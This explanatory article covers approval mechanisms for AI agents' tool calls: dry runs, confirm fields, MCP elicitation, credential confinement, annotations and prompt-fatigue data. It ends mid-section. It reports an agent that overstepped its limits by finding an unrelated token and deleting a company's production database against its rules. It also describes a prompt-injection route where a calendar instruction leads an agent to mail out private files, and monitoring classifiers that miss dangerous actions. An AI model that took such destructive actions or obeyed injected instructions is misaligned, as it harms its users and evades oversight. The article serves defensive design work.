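# Approval steps for AI agents' tool calls: dry runs, confirm fields, approval tokens and client-side tags

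## Tool calls, approvals and what an approval has to establish

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model calls a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes the task. Some tools only read data, for example by searching files or querying a database. Others delete records, pay invoices or send messages, actions that often can't be undone. An approval step makes such a call wait for an approver, a person entitled to decide whether the action may run.

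Approval steps are already common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026. In 15 of them, users approve or reject individual operations while the agent works, and none of the 21 relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. But "approval" can mean a click in a chat window, a field with the value `true` in a request, or a signed code from a separate service. How much protection each provides depends on where it enters the path from the model to the system that the action changes.

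### The path of a tool call

A tool call is a request, written by the model, that names a tool and gives its arguments. Two programs stand between the model and the outside system, such as a database, bank or mail service. The client runs the model, shows prompts to the user and passes on tool calls. The server offers the tools and carries out the action. Many clients and servers communicate through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Architecture* (2026) divides the client's side into a host application and the connections it opens, one for each server. These run as one application, so "client" can stand for both. The host enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions.

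In a hypothetical example, an employee at a small software company types a request to get rid of unused customer accounts. The company's server offers a tool, `delete_accounts`, which permanently deletes every account that matches a filter.

1. The client fetches the server's list of tools. The server's developers wrote every entry in it: the tool's name, a description in plain words, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes.
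2. The client puts these entries before the model, along with the employee's request.
3. The model writes the tool call: the name `delete_accounts` and the argument `"filter": "no login for 365 days"`. The employee never mentioned 365 days. The model chose the number.
4. The client wraps the call in a request and adds a request number, the protocol version, and its own name and capabilities. Before sending the request, the client can show it to the user.
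5. The server checks the arguments, finds that 14 accounts match, and sends the database an instruction to delete them. With the instruction goes a credential, such as a password or an access token, that the database accepts. This is the commit, the moment at which the action takes effect outside the agent.
6. The server writes a result, the client passes it to the model, and the model chooses its next step.

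AI Engineer's *model context protocol* describes a division in which the model proposes an operation and its arguments, and application code performs the accepted call. The model produces only text, so whatever delays the deletion has to be in ordinary code, in the client, the server or the database.

### Why an argument cannot show that a person agreed

Suppose the company's developers add a `confirm` argument and program the server to delete nothing unless it is `true`. When a call arrives with `confirm=true`, the model may have written that because the employee agreed, because it read in the tool's description that calls fail without it, or because a web page it had read contained an instruction to do so. The server receives the same bytes in all three cases.

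The server also cannot check the conversation to see whether the user approved a call. MCP is designed to keep the full history with the host and give each server only the information it needs, so a "yes, go ahead" in the chat window never reaches the server unless something passes it on. The server cannot assume that two calls belong together just because they came over the same connection, either. MCP has had no sessions since its July 2026 version, so each request is independent.

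A server that needs to link two calls returns a handle, an identifier such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that on a server that authenticates its callers, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's rights on every call. The same applies to a number that identifies a preview, the description of an action's expected effect. When the model sends that number back, the server can use it to confirm that the preview exists, but not to determine who, if anyone, read it.

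The client may already have asked the user for approval. The MCP specification says there should always be a person in the loop who can deny a tool call, and that clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the inputs first. But these are recommendations (marked SHOULD, not MUST), and the protocol prescribes no particular interface. The caller may not even be a model, since ordinary application code can also call a known tool through MCP. A bare request to run `delete_accounts` looks the same whether it comes from a client that showed it to an administrator, from a client whose user switched the prompts off, or from a script.

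So the decision has to travel in a part of the exchange that the model does not write. MCP provides one through elicitation, which lets a server ask the client to put a question to the user. The server answers the tool call with a question instead of a result. The client shows the question, then resends the original call with the user's answer in `inputResponses`, a field separate from the call's arguments. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) allows the user to accept, decline or cancel, where cancel means that the user closed the dialog without choosing. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists confirmation in the middle of a call as one use of elicitation. In it, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, mentions confirming the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

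The separate field is a real improvement because the model no longer writes the answer. But a client under an attacker's control could still fill in "accept" with no user present. The rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) take some account of this risk. A server may send a string of saved state for the client to return with the retry, and MCP requires servers to treat the returned string as attacker-controlled input and to protect it against tampering if it influences authorization.

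### Five facts behind an approval

Few actions need every check, but before the checking component acts on an approval, it may have to establish up to five facts: that a preview was made, that someone entitled to decide did so, that the decision covers this exact action, that the decision still fits the current data, and that nobody has used the approval before.

An approver sometimes needs a preview because a tool call's arguments may not show what it would affect. The filter "no login for 365 days" might match 14 accounts or 14,000, and an approver who sees only the filter has to guess. A dry run, which is a call that reports what the action would do without doing it, gives the number and the names. It adds little for a short email, because the arguments already include the recipient and the text, which are nearly everything worth seeing. Proof that a preview exists also doesn't show that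 anyone opened it.

An approval has to establish both that a person made the decision and that this person had the right to make it. The employee who typed the request may have no authority over customer accounts. The approver's identity therefore has to come from a login rather than a text field. Sample code makes this mistake easy to copy. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, the Approve button passes the approver's name as the fixed string "admin". That is fine in a demonstration, but in production anyone able to call the function behind the button could approve under any name, unless the developers added a check. MCP's elicitation rules are stricter. They require remote servers that store state about a user to take that user's identity, where possible, from the credentials obtained through MCP's authorization process.

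An approval also has to match the action that is carried out. If the approver agreed to a filter of 365 days and the model then sends one of 90 days, the approval doesn't cover the new call. This can happen without an attack. MCP encourages clients to pass tool errors back to the model so that it can retry with adjusted arguments, but a call with different arguments is a new action. In this example, the new call puts different accounts at risk, even though the tool and the task are the same.

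Identical arguments can still produce a different effect later. While the request waits, one of the 14 account holders may log in, and other accounts may pass the 365-day mark. The filter is then unchanged, but the list the approver saw is wrong. A stale approval is one that no longer fits the action because time, arguments or data have changed. How much this matters depends largely on how long the request waits. Cloudflare gives minutes as the typical wait for an MCP elicitation, and months or years for an approval that its workflow service holds open.

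An approval most needs to be single-use when repeating the call does harm. For example, a client that receives no reply may well send its request again and pay the same invoice twice. Deleting the same 14 accounts twice changes nothing the second time, but if the approval stays valid for the filter that selected them, the agent could reuse the approval next month to delete customers no approver ever saw listed.

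Establishing all five facts does not show that the decision was a good one. Wang and colleagues describe users turning into "OK-button machines" under a stream of prompts, and a tired administrator's click still passes every check if they are the right administrator and were shown the right preview.

### Four ways to obtain the decision

Four mechanisms supply these facts in different combinations.

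- With a dry run as the first call, the server simulates the action and returns a preview, and the real action needs a further call.
- A confirm field is an argument such as `confirm=true` that turns a previewed call into a real one, and the server accepts it only after a preview.
- An approval token is a short-lived value, issued apart from the tool call, that the server demands before it acts.
- An approval tag is a mark that the client sets on a pending tool call to record that the user approved or refused it.

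### Credential confinement

Each of these mechanisms protects the 14 accounts only if the deletion has to pass through it. Suppose the server refuses every call to `delete_accounts` without a valid approval, but the database password is also in a settings file on the machine where the agent runs. An agent with a terminal tool can read the file, connect to the database and delete the accounts without calling `delete_accounts`, so the check never runs. To prevent this, the component that checks the approval must be the only one that holds the credential for the action. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) treats this restriction, credential confinement, as a precondition of any enforceable approval.

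Before agents, someone who approved a code change on GitHub typically held the login session that authorized the merge, so the person who decided could also act. With an agent, the reviewer reads the change in one place while the agent's process may hold the merge credential in another. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents are especially exposed. Claude Code and Cursor restrict file and network access, but the terminal commands they run can typically use the user's own credentials.

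In 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of the rental-software company PocketOS, according to an account that comes mainly from its founder, Jer Crane, as reported in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The agent, running in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also authorized every other operation in Railway's interface, including deleting volumes. One call removed the database and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that some months of data were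 not fully recoverable, while Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed the recovery.

Railway's interface had no confirmation step for the deletion, and the agent could reach a token with far broader permissions than its purpose required. An approval check inside a separate tool server would not have fixed either problem, since anyone with that token could call Railway directly. The agent's own rules forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, but they did not prevent the deletion. Techzine fairly concludes that rules in prompts are not enforceable controls.

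Bindschaedler and colleagues outline three ways to confine a credential, which a deployment can combine. The system can create a short-lived token for one action and give it only to the checking component. Network rules can block the agent's processes from reaching the outside system directly, so that every request goes through a proxy that checks for an approval. Or the operating system can isolate the agent's tools from both the credential and the network, leaving them a single channel for requesting the action. The paper assumes confinement without testing it and leaves open whether any given agent product enforces it.

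MCP helps with part of this. When a server needs a user's credential for a third-party service, the protocol forbids passing the credential through the client. The server instead sends the user to a web page and then stores the credential itself, bound to that user's identity, so the model never sees it. But the rule covers only credentials that a server obtains this way, not a second copy in a forgotten file, like the one at PocketOS.

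When the client performs the approval check, as it does with an approval tag, the credential it uses to reach the server must also be kept from the agent. If the agent can read that credential, it can use a short script to send the `delete_accounts` request directly to the server, without the employee seeing a prompt.

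## Deciding which calls stop for approval

An agent that asks for approval before every call buries the few dangerous requests among searches and file reads. Before they build an approval step, developers therefore need to sort the tools into those whose calls can run freely, those whose calls have to wait for an approver, and those the agent shouldn't have.

### Sorting the tools

Whether a call should stop for approval depends first on whether it changes anything. *Write Operations*, a guide to the security company Zscaler's MCP server, counts listing, searching, validating and dry runs as reading, and creating, updating, deleting, activating and resetting as writing. The server's code declares each tool as read or write, so nobody has to infer this from its name.

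Whether a call that writes should stop for approval depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. A permanently deleted customer account, for example, cannot be restored. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user, lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without any review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that developers can inspect those edits afterwards through version control, which keeps the earlier versions.

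A call can also do lasting harm without deleting anything, if it sends data or money outside the organisation. Anthropic describes an agent that, to share a script for debugging, wrote a command to post it on GitHub's public snippet service. The script might have been confidential, and nobody can reliably recall something once outsiders have copied it. Emails and many payments are also hard to take back.

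Finally, there is the reach of a single call. A tool that takes one account number can delete one account, while `delete_accounts` takes a filter and can delete any number. A terminal tool has the widest reach, because the model can write any command into it. For a company like the one in the running example, the sorting might come out like this:

| Tool | Writes? | Can staff undo it? | Leaves the company? | Reach of one call | Treatment |
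|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_accounts` | No | Nothing to undo | No | Any number of accounts | Run |
| `add_note` | Yes | Yes | No | One account | Run and log |
| `draft_email` | Yes | Yes | No | One draft | Run |
| `send_email` | Yes | No | Yes | Named recipients | Ask |
| `delete_accounts` | Yes | No | No | Any number of accounts | Preview, then ask |
| `run_command` | Depends on the command | Depends | Depends | Open-ended | Remove, or ask |

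These classes apply to tools, but much of the risk comes from a call's arguments. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that is allowed to search files for prices and later uses the same tool to search the user's entire home directory. A permission tied to the tool's name covers both searches. The paper instead describes each call by the data it takes in, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. A rule can then allow searches under `/project/sales/` and stop the same tool everywhere else.

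A call also deserves an approval prompt more when the agent guessed the target than when the user named it. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The 365-day limit in the `delete_accounts` call is a similar guess.

### MCP's tool annotations

A client often connects to servers that other people wrote, and its developers can't sort those tools by reading the code. MCP gives server developers a way to describe them. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains four yes-or-no annotations, which have been part of the standard since March 2025:

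- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool doesn't modify its environment.
- `destructiveHint` means that its changes may destroy something, where a value of false promises that it only adds.
- `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect.
- `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does.

The annotations default to the most cautious values, so if a server's developers leave them out, the client should assume that the tool makes changes, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with external systems. If a client trusts the server, it might skip the approval prompt when `readOnlyHint` is true and show a warning when `destructiveHint` is true.

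But the server's developers write these values, and MCP has no way to check them. A malicious server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The maintainers decided to call every annotation a hint, require clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. The official MCP schema adds that clients should never make tool-use decisions based on annotations from untrusted servers.

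A client may ignore `destructiveHint` and still follow the protocol, so a server developer who needs deletions to wait for approval has to build that wait into the server.

Accurate annotations also leave gaps. `send_email` only adds a message, so its developers can truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false even though nobody can take the message back. None of the four annotations gives the number of records a call can affect. Each annotation also describes only one tool, but the danger can come from a combination of tools. The maintainers cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three may read an attacker's instruction in a calendar event and then mail private files to the attacker. A client that assesses each tool separately would let the calendar and file tools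 run without approval because they only read data. As of March 2026, five open proposals would add annotations or related features, some of them aimed at this problem.

### Controls that come before any prompt

The most dependable way to stop a call is to withhold the tool. GitHub (2025) lets users of its MCP server enable individual tools by name. The server also has a read-only mode. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* says this mode overrides every other setting and disables write tools even when the configuration enables them. The source code quoted in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* filters out every tool whose `readOnlyHint` isn't true. GitHub can rely on this annotation for enforcement because it controls both the annotation and the filter. Users also get fewer interruptions, because the code editor VS Code skips permission prompts for the read-only tools, according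 to GitHub. Only about 17% of users turn the mode on, by Model Context Protocol's count.

Zscaler instead starts with all write tools off. To enable any of them, an operator has to set a flag and supply an allowlist of the tools that may run. The list accepts patterns, so `zia_update_*_rule` allows tools that update rules but none that create or delete them. For automated pipelines with no person to ask, Zscaler recommends allowing creation and updates but not deletion. Deletions that an operator enables still need a confirmation, which no setting can switch off.

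Changes made with one group of Zscaler's tools stay pending until someone calls a separate activation tool. If the operator leaves that tool off the allowlist, the agent can prepare a whole set of firewall changes, but a person has to activate them.

Email divides the same way. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a Gmail tool, `create_draft`, that saves a message and returns only the draft's identifier. The documented toolset has no sending tool, as the software vendor Drag points out, so the user has to open the draft and press Send. In doing so, the user approves the exact text that goes out, and the developers don't have to build an approval step. Users should check which connector they have, because Drag reports that Claude's built-in Gmail connector has been able to send on paid plans since August 2026.

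All of this works only if the agent can't reach the credential by another route, as it did at PocketOS.

### How people answer frequent prompts

For the remaining calls, the developer has to decide how often to ask for approval. The most quoted number on this is that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. It comes from Anthropic's article on building auto mode, which mentions it in passing and gives no sample or period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

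Neither number shows that people approve carelessly. Suppose 3 of every 100 prompts concern a bad action. Users who read everything and rejected exactly those three would approve 97%, and so would users who rejected three at random. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no. However, a developer may reject a plan because it is poorly designed rather than dangerous.

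To measure how carefully people review permission prompts, researchers need prompts with a known right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

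This is much better evidence than an approval rate, but it has weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or customers of their own at risk, and developers may be more careful on a real production system. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its own product. Even so, these flaws would have to be very large to explain a miss rate of 86%.

 

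The classifier behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude plans in August 2026, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

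Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either run Claude Code in the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. In a user study by Li and colleagues, 13 of 16 participants said they use "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

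### Per call, per plan, per batch or standing

Asking less often means letting one decision cover more calls, and there are several ways to do that.

| Form of approval | What the approver decides on | Cost to the approver | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per call | One call and its arguments | An interruption every time | Reflexive clicking |
| Per plan | The intended steps, before work starts | One longer read | Later calls depart from the plan |
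| Per batch | A list of exact calls | One longer read, after a wait | A bad item hides in a long list, or the data change |
| Standing rule | A class of future calls | Little after the first decision | The rule covers calls nobody foresaw |

A plan gives the approver context that a single command lacks. But a plan such as "remove unused accounts, then email the owners" doesn't name the accounts, so someone has to judge whether each later call falls within it. That judgement is hard to automate. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted consent that didn't cover the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.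 Plan approval works best for settling a task's direction, with separate prompts for the irreversible steps.

A batch of calls awaiting approval keeps each call's exact arguments. For example, an agent might collect four deletions for the approver to review together at the end of the day. This reduces interruptions more than reading time. It suits work that can wait, provided the approver can reject one item without rejecting the rest.

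Standing rules save the most time, and their safety depends almost entirely on how narrow they are. Li and colleagues collected 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls, and marked 291 calls that went beyond what the user had earlier authorised. In one, an agent working in one project's folder deleted a folder belonging to another. "Always Allow" for a whole tool, by design, caught none of the 291, and Auto mode caught 6. The researchers' own system, ConLeash, caught 278 by tying each permission to a folder, recipient or similar limit. The comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers marked the sessions using the same definition of a boundary that it enforces. Many of the 291 calls may also have been harmless, but the comparison does show how much a tool-wide permission lets through.

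People seem willing to use narrower rules if a client offers them. In the user study, each of the 16 participants did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. They chose a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, which limited every such permission, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Under ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls needed no prompt because an existing permission covered them. The study is small, and these figures don't measure whether participants refused dangerous calls.

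Standing permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" clicks keep widening an agent's scope and that products have no principled way to narrow it. An expiry date is a simple remedy, as is a fixed prohibition that outranks every permission, such as "never send files outside this folder to external recipients". ConLeash users wrote 48 such rules in plain language, and the system enforced 45. The other three were too vague to translate, like "don't touch my photos".

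A rule can also be much broader than it looks. Permission to run any Python script amounts to permission to run any command, because a script can start other programs. Anthropic's auto mode sets such rules aside for this reason.

### An example with 400 calls a day

Suppose an agent makes 400 calls in an eight-hour day. Forty of them write data, including 4 that delete it. The approver takes 20 seconds to read and answer each prompt.

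| When the client asks | Prompts a day | Time a day | Deletions among the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 400 | 2 h 13 min 20 s | 1 in 100 |
| Every write | 40 | 13 min 20 s | 1 in 10 |
| Every deletion | 4 | 1 min 20 s | All |

Few people will spend over two hours a day answering prompts. If an approver spends only 13 minutes on the first rule's prompts, the same time the second rule takes, each prompt gets two seconds, which is enough to click but not to read. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. With calls spread evenly, the first rule passes that number about an hour into the day, and the other two never reach it. But the testers refused only about 17% even early on, so reducing the number of prompts won't make approval reliable by itself.

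Asking only about deletions lets the other 36 writes through, whatever they do. If 6 of those send email to customers, the client should ask about them too. That makes 10 prompts a day, which take 3 minutes 20 seconds in total. The remaining 30 writes can run with just a log entry if staff can undo them.

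## Making the first call a dry run

Approvers have more time to read each prompt when they are asked less often, but they can't learn much from the filter in a `delete_accounts` call. A dry run adds a preview of what the call would do, which the server returns without changing anything.

### What a preview contains

When the model calls `delete_accounts` with `dry_run=true`, the server goes through most of the steps of a real deletion.

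1. It checks that the caller may delete accounts. A caller without that right should get an error and no preview, because a list of customers is itself worth protecting.
2. It turns the filter into an exact condition. "No login for 365 days" doesn't settle when the count starts, or whether it covers someone who signed up last week and hasn't logged in yet.
3. It looks up the accounts that meet the condition, and the records that would disappear with them.
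4. It returns the result and stops before any write.

In the running example, the result might look like this:

```json
{
  "executed": false,
  "action": "delete_accounts",
  "condition": "last login before 2025-10-07 09:30 UTC",
  "never_logged_in": "excluded",
  "count": 14,
  "account_ids": [
    "A-1009", "A-1022", "A-1047", "A-1063", "A-1118",
    "A-1140", "A-1175", "A-1203", "A-1266", "A-1291",
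    "A-1304", "A-1358", "A-1377", "A-1412"
  ],
  "also_deletes": { "support_tickets": 31 },
  "reversible": false,
  "not_simulated": ["subscriptions at the billing provider"]
}
```

The approver can now look up A-1412 and see that it belongs to a customer who pays every year and rarely logs in. The 31 support tickets matter too. CLI Agent Spec's *Side Effects & Destructive Operations*, a set of design rules for command-line tools that agents use, has a sample preview for deleting a single user. It shows the user's name, the number of related records (234) and that the deletion is irreversible. Without the record count, the request would appear to delete only one row.

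A list of 14,000 identifiers won't fit on a screen. For deletions by filter, Google's *Criteria-based delete*, a design rule for its own programming interfaces, requires the preview to give a count and a sample of the names. It suggests about 100 names, enough to catch "clearly obvious mistakes", but a sample that size can miss less obvious ones. Suppose the filter matches 14,000 accounts and 140 of them, or 1%, are customers the company wants to keep. A random sample of 100 will contain none of the 140 about 36% of the time. Showing the first 100 matches can be worse, because if the server lists the oldest accounts first and the mistakes are all among the newest, the approver will never see one. Google therefore wants each interface's documentation to state which kind of sample it returns.

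Google also advises against offering deletion by filter in most interfaces, because it makes losing a lot of data too easy. As a compromise, the agent can use a filter in the dry run and then delete by identifier. The real call then lists the 14 accounts, so it can't delete any account that wasn't in the preview.

The preview usually reaches the model before it reaches a person, and the program running the model may shorten it on the way. Pixir's *Agent ergonomics* (2026), a design decision for an agent program, requires the program to cut long tool output before the model gets it and to mark the cut. If the client builds the approver's prompt from the shortened text, the approver gets an incomplete list. The count should therefore be a separate field near the top, where a cut won't remove it.

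### Four strengths of dry run

Servers differ greatly in how much they check during a dry run. The weakest kind of dry run checks only permissions. For example, when a caller sets the `DryRun` parameter in EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, EC2 checks whether the caller has the required permissions but doesn't make the request, according to AWS's *dryRun*. An agent about to shut down a machine would learn that it's allowed to, but not that the company's shop runs on that machine.

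EC2 also reports a successful dry run as an error. A caller with the right permissions gets the error `DryRunOperation`, and one without them gets `UnauthorizedOperation`. A model may well treat `DryRunOperation` as a failure and try something else. A developer who puts EC2 behind a tool server should replace that error with a message saying that the caller has permission and that nothing has happened.

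In some other Amazon services, `DryRun` checks more than permissions. AWS's *testing permissions* describes a `DryRun` for the company's encryption-key service that also checks whether the caller has specified the parameters correctly. The data-streaming service Kinesis added its own `DryRun` in September 2026. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature Now Supported by Kinesis* (2026) found in a hands-on test that it checks both permissions and parameters without reading or writing data.

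Server-side validation goes further, because the server runs the request through its normal checks and stops before storing anything. Google's *Change validation* says that when a request sets `validate_only`, the server must perform every permission check and validation that a live request would get, and must fail the request if it finds that the live one would fail. The server should return the same response as the live call, leaving out values that don't exist yet, such as an automatically generated identifier. Actual products can return less. The Google Ads API returns only errors for a validated request, so an approver would have to take an empty response to mean that the request had passed.

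Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, returns a fuller preview. When a user runs `kubectl apply --dry-run=server`, the server fills in default values, validates the object and passes it through its admission controllers, which inspect or alter each request before the server stores the object. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the user then gets back the final object, including anything the controllers changed. An approver can see, for example, that a company-wide rule has added a memory limit that wasn't in the original request.

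But a dry run can have side effects of its own. *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design document for the feature, gives quotas as an example. The quota controller reduces the available allowance when a request arrives, before anyone knows whether the request will succeed, and a separate process corrects the figure later. Unless the controller can distinguish dry runs from real requests, previewing a new service would use up part of the quota. The designers therefore changed the interface so that built-in controllers can recognise dry runs. For controllers that companies add, Kubernetes processes a dry run only if every one of them explicitly declares that it has no dry-run side effects.

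Even a valid request may fail once it starts to run. According to Knative, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, a server dry run starts no programs and doesn't contact external systems. A request that names a software image no longer in the company's image store can therefore pass the dry run and fail afterwards.

Terraform, which creates and changes cloud infrastructure from configuration files, can save a preview and later execute it. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how the program compares the current state of the infrastructure with the configuration and lists the changes that would make them match. The `-out` option writes this list to a file, which `terraform apply` can then execute. The planning options have no effect at that stage because the file already contains the final decisions. Terraform therefore executes the same list that the approver reviewed.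 An unsaved plan is only a description and may no longer hold if the infrastructure changes in the meantime.

A plan is a prediction, and its accuracy depends on what Terraform reads first. The option `-refresh=false` makes planning faster by skipping the check of the real infrastructure, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong. An agent that uses this option to save time makes the preview less reliable without changing how it looks. The saved plan file can also leak secrets because it holds the full configuration and every planned value in cleartext, including values that Terraform hides on the screen. Developers shouldn't give the raw file to a model or attach it to an approval request that many people can open.

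The strongest dry run carries out the action on a copy of the data. Neon, a company that hosts Postgres databases, offers this for schema changes (changes to a database's tables and columns) through two MCP tools. `prepare_database_migration` creates a temporary branch, a copy of the database that shares unchanged data with the original, and applies the change there. The agent can then query the branch to check the result. `complete_database_migration` applies the change to the main branch and deletes the temporary one. Because the change runs on a copy of the existing rows, the agent sees any errors they cause, such as two users having the same email address when the change requires every address to be unique.

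A trial on a copy shows effects that the other methods can only predict, including those of triggers, which are rules stored in a database that run when rows change. If deleting an account triggers the deletion of its support tickets, the tickets disappear from the copy and the preview can count them. When no copy is available, the tool can run the deletion inside a transaction on the live database and cancel it at the end. This also runs the triggers, but it can lock real rows until the transaction ends, and if a trigger sends a request to a mail service, cancelling the transaction doesn't stop the mail. A trial on a copy can also send real mail if the copy is connected to outside services. The copy also lacks the live database's traffic, so the trial won't show that customers would have to wait if a change locked a large table for a minute.

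Outside services are the hardest part to simulate. *Request Validation*, a set of study notes on interface design, suggests that a dry run may read from another service, but can include a call that would change something there only if that service also supports validation requests. In the example, the server can safely look up which of the 14 customers still have a subscription at the billing provider. It can't simulate cancelling a subscription unless the provider offers a dry run too. If the provider doesn't, the subscriptions belong under `not_simulated`.

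For `delete_accounts`, the four kinds would give the approver the following:

| Kind of dry run | What the approver learns | What the approver doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | The agent's login may delete accounts | Which accounts, or how many |
| Validation | The server would accept the filter | The number of accounts, unless the developers add a count |
| Saved plan | The 14 accounts, in a list the server can later execute | Effects of triggers that the planning code leaves out |
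| Trial on a copy | The 14 accounts and the 31 tickets that a trigger deletes | The billing provider's response, and delays under live traffic |

Some agent programs also have a language model predict the effects, which is much weaker than any of these. *Dry-Run*, a tutorial notebook, asks a model to estimate what a proposed command would do. For a command that deletes users who signed up more than 30 days ago, the model predicted that about 1,000 rows would be deleted. The demonstration had no database, so the number was a guess. On a scale of irreversibility from 1 to 5, the model gave 2 to adding a line to a notes file and 1 to emailing 50 customers, although the added line is easier to undo. The tutorial points out that the ratings are inconsistent and suggests basing the prediction on real files and schemas. An approver who saw "about 1,000 rows" in a prompt couldn't tell whether it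 was an estimate or a count, so the code that would carry out the action should produce the preview.

### When the model leaves the argument out

A dry run helps only if it happens before the real action. The model can leave out any argument that the schema doesn't require, so if the dry-run argument is optional, the tool's design determines whether a call without it previews the action or carries it out.

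| Design | Effect of a call without the argument | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| `dry_run`, default false | The server deletes 14 accounts | The approver never gets a preview |
| `dry_run`, default true | The server returns a preview | The agent reports a deletion that didn't happen |
| Separate preview and execute tools | There is no argument to omit | The model calls the execute tool first |

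Dry-run parameters in ordinary programming interfaces commonly default to false, and AWS's *dry run* documents one example. The study notes on interface design defend this default by arguing that a default of true would stop ordinary requests from doing their job. That is reasonable for conventional software, where a developer writes a call once, tests it and leaves it alone. But a model writes every call anew, so it may include the argument in one call and omit it from the next.

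Under Google's rule for deletions by filter, a request that doesn't set the `force` argument returns the count and the sample without deleting anything. An agent that forgets the argument may tell the employee that it has deleted the accounts when it has only listed them, so the example preview puts `"executed": false` first. The default is still the cautious choice, because the employee can correct a false report by running the call again, but nobody can reverse a deletion that way.

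Developers also need to check that the argument works. Google Cloud's *Method* documents how to delete user events, such as records of searches, from its Discovery Engine service. The method accepts a `force` argument, but Google hasn't implemented it yet, so every request permanently deletes the matching events regardless of the value. Google tells users to test their filter with the list command instead. In a similar method for another Google Cloud product, `force=false` returns the expected count and deletes nothing. For deleting an agent's stored memories, Google Cloud describes `force=false` as validating the request without executing it. An agent could easily use `force=false` the same way with Discovery Engine and delete the data it was supposed to preview. Before giving an agent a tool, developers should try the dry run on disposable data and compare the data before and after. Neon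 has automated a check like this. Its test, copied in Glama's *prepare database migration.eval*, compares the main branch's schema before and after the preparation step and passes the run only if the two are identical.

A caller can also include the argument and still get it wrong. Gustavo Maia (2021), in *How to initialize a Google Ads Client Service to only validate*, described setting `validate_only` on the client object and then finding that his changes had gone live. Under Google's validation rule, the argument goes in each request. A model can make a similar mistake by writing `dryrun` instead of `dry_run`. A server that ignores unknown arguments will then treat `dry_run` as missing and, if the default is false, delete the accounts. The server should reject unknown arguments with an error. Developers can also make `dry_run` a required argument with no default, so that leaving it out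 produces an error too.

Separate tools, such as `preview_delete_accounts` and `delete_accounts`, have another advantage. MCP's annotations and most allowlists apply to a whole tool. If one tool both previews and deletes, its developers have to label it destructive, and a careful client will ask the user for permission even for previews. With two tools, developers can accurately mark the preview tool with `readOnlyHint`, so the client can run it without a prompt and still ask before every deletion. An operator can also allow the preview tool and block the delete tool. Separate tools are usually the better design for destructive actions, although the model can still skip the preview unless the server requires it.

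Pixir's design allows a dry-run mode for a whole turn, meaning everything the agent does in response to one request, as well as a `dry_run` argument on individual calls. While the mode is on, tools that would write return a plan instead, even if the model didn't set `dry_run`. This suits a first pass through an unfamiliar job, where an employee wants to see all the intended changes before allowing any.

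### A preview records no decision

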